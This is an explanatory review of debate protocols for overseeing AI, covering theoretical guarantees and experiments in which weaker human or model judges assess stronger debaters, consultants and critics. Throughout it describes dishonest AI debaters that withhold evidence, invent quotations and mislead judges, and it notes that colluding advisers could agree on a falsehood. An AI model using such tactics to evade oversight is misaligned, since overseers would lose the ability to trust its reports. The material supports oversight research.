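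The safety guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still gain from lying about some of them. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so training would have to let him keep adapting to her. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could use it in practice. The proof's upper bound on the computation Bob's strategy needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is already about a billion when q is 10. The examples with 99 studies and 100 steps illustrate the idea, but the bound would be useless at that size.

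The theorem makes it possible to tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. She can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels, if she can give correct answers with stable arguments, and she earns less if she can't. But for ρ = 4 and three levels this threshold is 1/256, so it would take many debates to measure whether her average reaches it.

An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and a 2025 safety case for debate relied on that version. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and later joined as coauthors. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

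### Random checks and their limit

Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in 2026. In this one, Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. As Li and colleagues describe it, each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
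3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more, and the debate moves to it.

At the bottom, a person checks the one claim that is left. Alice loses if she was wrong about it.

Bob measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims whose errors would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is the *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to stability. In the drug example, it takes 17 errors to overturn a majority of 66, so each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

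This gives a short proof that Bob will sometimes catch a lie. If Alice's claim is false, some of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong, and correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Those answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1. Bob picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, and the total weight of all the answers is at most ρ, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another false claim at the next level. Over d levels, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

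With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 290 debates, each ending in a single human judgement, would give a 99% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything could take far more work. If each claim had 99 subclaims, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every individual question. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and Bob's method works against any lie, so neither has to adapt to the other. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they haven't trained any debaters this way. But a lying Alice might still have a 63 in 64 chance of winning a single debate, which is so close to an honest Alice's certain win that the difference gives only a weak training signal.

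Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask questions and see the answers but can't use knowledge of how people reach them. Suppose an argument has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any way of choosing m questions, some set of errors at the bottom would reverse the conclusion, but those questions would be unlikely to hit it. The chance of accepting the claim then differs by at most m/ρᵈ between the cases with and without these errors. With ρ = 4 and three levels, being right 90% of the time in both cases takes at least 52 questions.

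This limit doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human judgement. The limit counts questions from Bob and the judge together, including those Bob answers by predicting what people would say, and in doubly-efficient debate Bob has to check the entire argument.

Getting past the limit would require something other than the answers themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice might help. They think it implausible that anyone could describe human judgement precisely enough to stop treating it as a black box.

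It is also unclear how much the protocol still needs an opponent. Bob only has to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true, and a trusted program could in principle calculate this. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi go further and design protocols with a single AI system and no opponent. One of them works when the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. Li and colleagues describe this condition as a special case of theirs, although the two approaches cover different problems overall.

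Nobody has yet measured how many practical questions have arguments as robust as these protocols require. A scientific question with many independent studies might have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a legal contract in 2023 as an example of work that people would want to check, but a contract probably wouldn't have such an argument, since one misplaced comma can cost millions. The claim that every clause is correct fails if any clause is wrong, so for 500 clauses its sensitivity is 500, and Bob would have to go through the whole contract.

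## Can a judge who cannot read the source text pick the honest side?

In theory, a good debate ends in a claim that the judge can check. When the dispute is about a document, the easiest thing to check is a quotation, and several experiments use quotations this way. The debaters read a story that the judge can't see. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, and software confirms that each quotation is in the text. As with pixels in the digit game, debaters can choose which quotations to reveal but can't fake them. Here, though, they can also say whatever they like about what they reveal.

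Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For each question, the experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They prefer questions that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone gets right with unlimited time. Because the stories are fictional, the judge can't know the answer in advance. Julian Michael, who led one of the experiments, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that having read the story is a stand-in for expertise. If debate lets a judge who hasn't read the story match someone who has, it might also help experts supervise systems that know more than they do.

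### Ninety seconds with the story

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could look at the story, but only had time to read a small part of it.

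The judges worked under three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. The researchers split the questions into three groups by how they had picked the wrong answer. In every group, the judges did best with quotations and no arguments. Across the groups, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations, and 67.7% to 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

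So the quotations helped judges, even though writers defending wrong answers had chosen half of them. The arguments added no further help. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument.

The two arguments in this experiment didn't respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well. Their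 other decisions were wrong answers or abstentions. When the researchers gave the judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

These experiments were a demanding test because the judges had the quotations in both conditions. They measured how much short arguments help a judge who already has evidence, not how much debate as a whole helps a judge who would otherwise have no help. The judges also could not question anyone.

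### Debaters from a university team

Michael and colleagues changed both the comparison and the debates. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. The 19 participants, who included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, took turns as debaters and judges. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. A consultant had twice as much space, to make up for having no opponent.

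Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and the researchers scored them by

S = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term rewards honest probabilities. The second discourages the judge from asking for so many quotations that the story is no longer hidden.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Someone who had read the story would score an estimated 92.5%. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 in consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

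Consultancy looks worse by the judges' scores than by their accuracy. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, and the penalty for length accounts for at most about 0.2 of that −1.24. They were right three times out of four after a consultancy, but they were so confident in some of their mistakes that they would have scored better by stopping at once with 50% on each answer. Judges of debates were overconfident too, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

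In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld the decisive evidence and the judge's questions hadn't brought it out. In debates, an opponent can quote that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, the honest debater had often missed useful evidence (46% of mistakes), or the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing their mind (33%). Better debaters and a rule against stopping early might prevent some of these errors. But the researchers point out that better debaters would also include better liars, and that the human liars in their study may have missed strategies that work.

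The researchers also replaced the human experts with OpenAI's GPT-4 and kept human judges. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no clear difference to accuracy. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the correct one. It also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared.

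### Language models that argue better

Khan and colleagues set out to make language models more convincing. Their debaters wrote three rounds of up to 150 words each, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers mainly used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling.

They tested these debaters on 21 people, who made 953 judgements about 47 questions, and on language models that hadn't seen the stories.

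| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

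The human result is strong evidence that debate beats consultancy in this setting. The comparison with judging without arguments is a little less exact, because the 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Debate also beat consultancy for model judges on a larger set of 400 questions, and Kenton and colleagues later found a similar advantage when judges could not read the stories.

People also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on these was 94%. Combining six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to up to 98%. A developer who could use several judges or leave some questions undecided might therefore get accuracy well above 88%.

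It is less clear that the back-and-forth of debate was responsible. Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the debaters couldn't see each other's arguments in the first round. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round. These results suggest that much of the benefit may come from seeing the best evidence for both answers. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because one side refutes the other's lies.

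### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

More persuasive models made the judge more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. What persuasion can change in each case helps explain the difference.

In a debate between two copies of a model, persuasion that works equally well for both sides cancels out. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first rating is higher by g points, the honest copy's chance of winning is

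1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

A 100-point gap gives a 64% chance, and a 200-point gap gives 76%. Raising both ratings by the same amount leaves the chance unchanged, so judge accuracy rises only if the gap widens. The gap widened in these experiments because models that were more persuasive overall gained more when defending the truth.

Nothing cancels out in consultancy. Suppose the judge believes a correct consultant with probability c and a wrong one with probability i. Since half the consultants are wrong,

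win rate = (c + i)/2

judge accuracy = ½ + (c − i)/2

If a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 60% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, the consultant wins 75% of the time overall and the judge is right 65% of the time. If more persuasive consultants raise the first two rates to 95% and 85%, the overall win rate rises to 90% and the judge's accuracy drops to 55%. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer have more room to improve, because the judge already believed most of those arguing for the correct one. Khan and colleagues also suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers because developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, so picking the best of many attempts mostly improved their arguments for wrong answers.

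In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael object that the model judge was too easy to convince. It agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, though it should have expected half of them to be wrong. In the formulas, c can't exceed 100%, so a consultant with a win rate w of at least 50% limits judge accuracy to 1.5 − w. At a win rate of 90%, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues built this limit into their trend line for consultancy by adding an assumed point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy.

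The objection is convincing about the falling trend. With a judge trained to be less credulous, Arnesen and colleagues found no clear trend for consultancy, while accuracy in debate still rose with the debaters' skill. The objection also makes debate's 22-point lead with the model judge less impressive. It applies less to the 10-point lead with human judges, who were much harder to mislead.

There is some evidence that persuasive debaters help human judges too. When Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between two weaker models, accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. But the questions were different, so their difficulty could explain some of the gap. For model judges, Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters.

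Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested the same relationship by evolving the debaters' prompts instead of selecting individual arguments. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the less successful half and had a language model write variations on the rest. Prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in one experiment.

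That correlation is weaker support than it looks. The experiment used a small model and only ten questions, and the researchers made one of the seven styles deliberately inept by keeping its worst prompts. Including very bad debaters makes a correlation between skill and accuracy easier to find. In an example run, rationality was the most successful style for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Reedi and colleagues don't report what would have happened to accuracy if the evolution had continued. They call the result relatively weak evidence about optimal play.

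### What a quotation can settle

Verified quotations probably explain much of debate's success when the judge cannot read the text. Khan and colleagues gave a model judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. The arguments helped the dishonest side, as they may have done in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. Khan and colleagues kept them anyway because they make debates more natural to read. Most of their human judges said they relied mainly on quotations.

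Within each family of models, the more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations. In this setting, learning to persuade partly meant learning to find good evidence, which is easier when the evidence favours your side. A debater that could win without evidence might become more persuasive without getting better at finding it.

But a genuine quotation can support a false answer. In one of the stories used by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship has to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is that the masters are bounty hunters. The honest and dishonest writers both quoted the line in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself. The dishonest writer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true, but no quotation can show it. The honest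 debater in the digit game had the same difficulty when it needed a black pixel to tell a 5 from an 8. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that people had judged wrongly. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 67%, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

The judge also has to distrust unverified quotations. Model judges sometimes accepted invented ones despite instructions to trust only those marked as verified. Khan and colleagues expect their results to depend on some form of verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right. They suggest that debates in other subjects could use trusted data, simulations or experiments instead of quotations. A substitute may be harder to find when a model learned something in training but can't cite a source for it.

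### Letting the judge check a few facts

An experiment published in April 2026 found that checking the debaters' claims directly made a judge do worse when it could make only a few checks. A language model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, read the descriptions and debated each question three times, giving 318 debates. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters (8B).

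The judges couldn't see the descriptions, and the debaters had no verified quotations. Instead, a judge could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that could see the description, whether the description supported a particular claim. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
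| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With two questions, the 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater in 30 debates instead of 6, an increase too large to be chance. The result for 20 questions is much less certain because it comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would have about a one in seven chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

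The author read the debates that judges got right without asking questions but wrong after asking them, and found two main causes of these new mistakes. In the first, the judge checked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said it had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, and the oracle answered "no". The judge then lost confidence in the honest side. This cause accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes.

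In the second, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the whole argument. This error accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

The author doubts that the first problem reveals a weakness in debate, since a better-designed oracle might avoid it. The second seems more serious because people also tend to trust someone who has just been right. The second problem was less common with the larger judge, so more capable judges may be less prone to it, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

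The 1.9% is also difficult to interpret, although it seems to show that a judge with no evidence can almost always find the honest side, contrary to what Khan and colleagues expected. The experiment didn't test how often the judge would pick the right answer without a debate, and some wrong answers may simply have looked less plausible. The dishonest debaters may not have told very bold lies either. In the published sample debate, about whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy, the dishonest side doesn't deny that the country's iron output overtook its earlier bronze output, and argues only that this is misleading. A debater that invented production figures would have been a harder test for a judge with no way to check them.

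The judge also had to decide what to ask the oracle, although it knew less about the fictional worlds than either debater. In the theoretical protocols where one debater looks for the other's error, that debater chooses what the judge checks, and in the cat-or-dog game each debater chooses which pixel to reveal. If the honest debater had chosen the questions for the oracle, it might have used them to check the liar's weakest claim, but the experiment didn't test this.

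## Does debate help a judge who sees everything but reasons less well?

A judge who cannot read the source text can learn facts from the debaters that it cannot get elsewhere. If the judge already sees the whole problem, the debaters can only help it reason, and it might do just as well alone. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues compared these two situations, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks.

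Each task had 128 questions, each with two possible answers. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one, down to the small open model Gemma 7B. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that went with the question. The judge saw everything the debaters saw in the other six, which included mathematics, formal logic and college-level questions with images. One set of very hard science questions appeared in both groups, once with an explanatory article for the debaters and once without.

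Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters had the article. When the judge saw everything and was somewhat weaker than the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge alone. Carro and colleagues add that debate could lower accuracy in these results if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

Changing the number of turns or picking the best of several arguments made little difference. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than in earlier experiments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges lacked practice. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

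The results look better for debate when the AI system chooses which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so rewards based on its verdicts would not favour correct answers. In the debate version, where an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

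### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A proposer writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. Both then speak for two more rounds, after which a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

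The critic can agree with a solution it evaluates as correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. The measure treats "correct" and "incorrect" as two labels. For each label, precision is the share of answers given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of answers deserving the label that get it. Then

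F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375. Another judge labels 36 of the 60 correct solutions and 24 of the 40 wrong ones properly. Its accuracy is also 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.59.

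The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. For a sample of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, the last column gives the share in which the judge worked through the problem itself, first in consultancy and then in debate.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
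| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because a model rewarded for flawed solutions learns to produce more of them. Judges who heard only from the proposer tended to accept more solutions, whether right or wrong. The critic could counter this by naming an input that made a program fail or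 an example grid that the proposed rule didn't fit.

The gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. When the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge did better in consultancy. The extra text in a debate doesn't seem to explain the benefit, at least on code, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap.

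### When the critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions that must both hold. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge also has to check the critic's objections instead of summarising them as testimony.

Debate doesn't necessarily help a judge just because the debaters are better at checking solutions than solving problems. This was true of all the debater models, which solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but could correctly assess 76% to 91% of proposed solutions. Even so, some pairs gained nothing. In those pairs, the judge could already assess solutions about as well as the critic, so it had little to learn from the critic's opinion. The judge's own ability to solve problems was also a poor guide to whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved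 only one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points.

Both parts of the condition held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether one part alone would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that the condition may partly reflect how capable the models are overall.

The last column of the table covers only correct verdicts, so it overstates the evidence that successful judges check the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update with new experiments, also reports what judges did when the critic was wrong. The judge from the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right but only 46.6% when it was wrong. The researchers think the judges may mostly be "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

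That description seems a little too strong. A judge who always copied the critic would never be right when the critic was wrong, and this one was right nearly half the time. It also rejected some good advice, though. If we read these figures as accuracies and suppose that the critic is right 85% of the time, the judge is right in

0.85 × 87.5% + 0.15 × 46.6% = 81.4%

of cases, so it would have done better to copy the critic. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would lower the judge's score on them for other reasons. But in all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. A developer could have got almost the same result by asking the critic and ignoring the judge. The purpose of the judge is to cover cases in which nobody can trust the critic, and these experiments contained no critic that was trying to mislead.

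### Rebuttals and the mathematics results

The speeches after the critic's opening made almost no difference in the successful pairs. Judges who saw only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique takes much less compute to produce than a full debate. Later speeches may matter more during training, where Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

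The June update added three sets of hard mathematics problems, with more than 700 problems for each pair of models. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four versions of the task.

| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
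| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, which makes five successes among eight combinations of models and subject. But all three judges did worse after hearing the proposer's defence than after seeing the solution alone, so much of debate's gain over consultancy came from undoing this damage. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raised the stronger Qwen pair's score by 5 points, made no real difference to gpt-oss, and lowered the weaker Qwen pair's score by 5 points. The rebuttals seem to have caused that drop, since a single critique left the weaker pair's score unchanged.

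The successful pairs on code and logic pass this stricter comparison, with full debate beating the solution alone by 15 to 19 points. So debate can help a judge who sees everything, contrary to what the 2024 results might suggest, but the judge may need a capable critic and some ability to follow the critic's reasoning. The weakest judges made basic arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check the arguments.

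A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. A judge who guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 by accepting half of the solutions than by accepting nine in ten, and debate makes judges less inclined to accept. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the stronger Qwen pair on code, where the judge accepted 86.4% of solutions in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. Random guessing at those two rates would produce a macro-F1 difference of only about 1 point, but the observed difference was 14 points. Accuracy also rose with debate, by 7.6 percentage points for this pair on code and by about 11 for both pairs on the logic puzzles. It rose less on mathematics, by 2.5 points for the stronger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

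### Is it still a debate if the critic can agree?

The same commenter's more basic objection was that a critic free to agree is not an adversary. To the commenter, the setup looked more like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helpful assistant. Overseeing a system that might deceive people depends on how the judge copes with debaters who are trying to win.

The researchers accept that their debates were not adversarial. They argue that letting the critic choose its side makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer, and they plan to train models on both kinds of game. In their version of debate, the debaters would receive rewards or penalties only when they disagreed, except that both would receive a penalty if they agreed on a wrong answer.

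That penalty would require someone to discover that both models were wrong. If only the weak judge checked their answers, two models that agreed on a convincing mistake could escape the penalty. This is close to the collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid in 2018 by making debate zero-sum.

The objection limits what the results can show, but they are still useful. The honest critic helped on the stronger pairs. If it had helped nobody, that would have counted against debate, because the honest side would have had little to offer even in good conditions. It is still unknown how the same judges would do against a critic rewarded for condemning correct solutions, and their poor record when the critic was sincerely wrong is a reason for concern.

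All the pairs also came from the same family of models. A judge may find it easier to follow a critic that resembles it, but the two may miss the same errors. A critic from another developer might help more, or the judge might understand it less well.

### Advisers who settle their own disagreement

If a weak judge struggles to decide between two strong debaters, it may be better to have them work out who is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this idea, which they based on human mediation. It works as follows:

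1. Two AI advisers give different answers to a question and explain their reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the particular premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each reconsiders its answer in light of the crux, and either keeps it or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
5. The judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

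In the debates used for comparison, neither side could change its answer. Across three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time after the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement and 49.2% after a debate. One of the two starting answers was always correct, so 49.2% is about what a judge would get by picking one at random. The advantage over debate averaged 12.9 points, reached 27.5 points in some conditions, and was particularly large when the judge was much weaker than the advisers.

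A simple calculation shows why the judge's strength matters. Let A be the chance that the advisers agree on the right answer, B the chance that they agree on the wrong one, and D the chance that they still disagree at the end. Suppose the judge accepts any agreement, and picks the right side of a disagreement with probability q. Its accuracy is then

- after a debate: q
- after disagreement resolution: A + D × q

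Since A, B and D add up to 1, disagreement resolution does better exactly when

A / (A + B) > q

The judge's accuracy improves only if the advisers are right more often when they agree than the judge is when choosing between them. Suppose they agree on the right answer 50% of the time (A), agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time (B), and disagree 30% of the time (D). They are then right in about 71% of their agreements. The accuracy of a judge who can only guess rises from 50% to 65%, but that of a judge who picks the right side in 80% of debates falls to 74%, because the judge now also accepts the wrong answers the advisers agree on.

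Jiang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the advisers' confidence matches how often they are right, there is some level of judge ability below which disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate. This isn't guaranteed above that level, where the calculation suggests that debate can be better.

This method helps the weakest judges by giving them less to evaluate. Jiang and colleagues also show that when the advisers usually agree, the accuracy of the final answer depends almost entirely on the advisers. The researchers assume that both advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith, and accept that neither debate nor their own method would be safe with a fundamentally dishonest model. But in a debate, a model that knows the truth has an incentive to expose a lie. By contrast, two copies of a model that are told to reach agreement can do so at once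 if they share a false belief or a reason to deceive, which leaves the judge nothing to examine.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

A judge can also fail because it already has an opinion. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open whether people would be good enough judges. One reason for doubt is belief bias, the tendency to find an argument sound because one agrees with its conclusion. An honest debater may therefore lose even with a correct argument that the judge can follow.

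Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers beat consultancy by 10 points overall. Debate moved both groups towards the truth, but the improvement was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

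Most people already have views on vaccines or the climate, so Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting each belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market.

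Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements in three short turns. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total, each of whom judged only one item. About half held the false general belief at the start. Participants chose a statement, read the debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
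| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a new question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |

Debate produced a statistically significant gain, and consultancy produced none. But only 41% of the debate group were right beforehand, partly through bad luck, compared with 48.5% of people across the experiments. Because everyone was choosing between two statements, a group that starts low partly by chance will tend to move back towards 50% when it chooses again, even if it learns nothing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Taken alone, 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing.

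The other groups' results make it more likely that debate helped. People who later took part in a group discussion improved by 11 points from reading the debate, although the gain wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. The remaining debate group answered a new question about the same topic, to test whether the debate had changed their wider belief. They scored 58.4%, which is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result could be chance. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit, probably smaller than 16 points.

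Confident judgements were again more likely to be correct. Across the two groups that read a debate and then answered the same question again, 61.3% of all final judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Khan and colleagues found a much higher figure, 94%, at the same level of confidence when debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from a story.

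### Weaker models with the same beliefs

Language models judging the same debates gave mixed results. Without any added beliefs, most of the larger models already knew most of the answers. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

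Carro and colleagues then used instructions to give the judges either the true or the false general belief. Some judges with a false belief became more accurate after a debate and others became less accurate:

| Judge given the false belief | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

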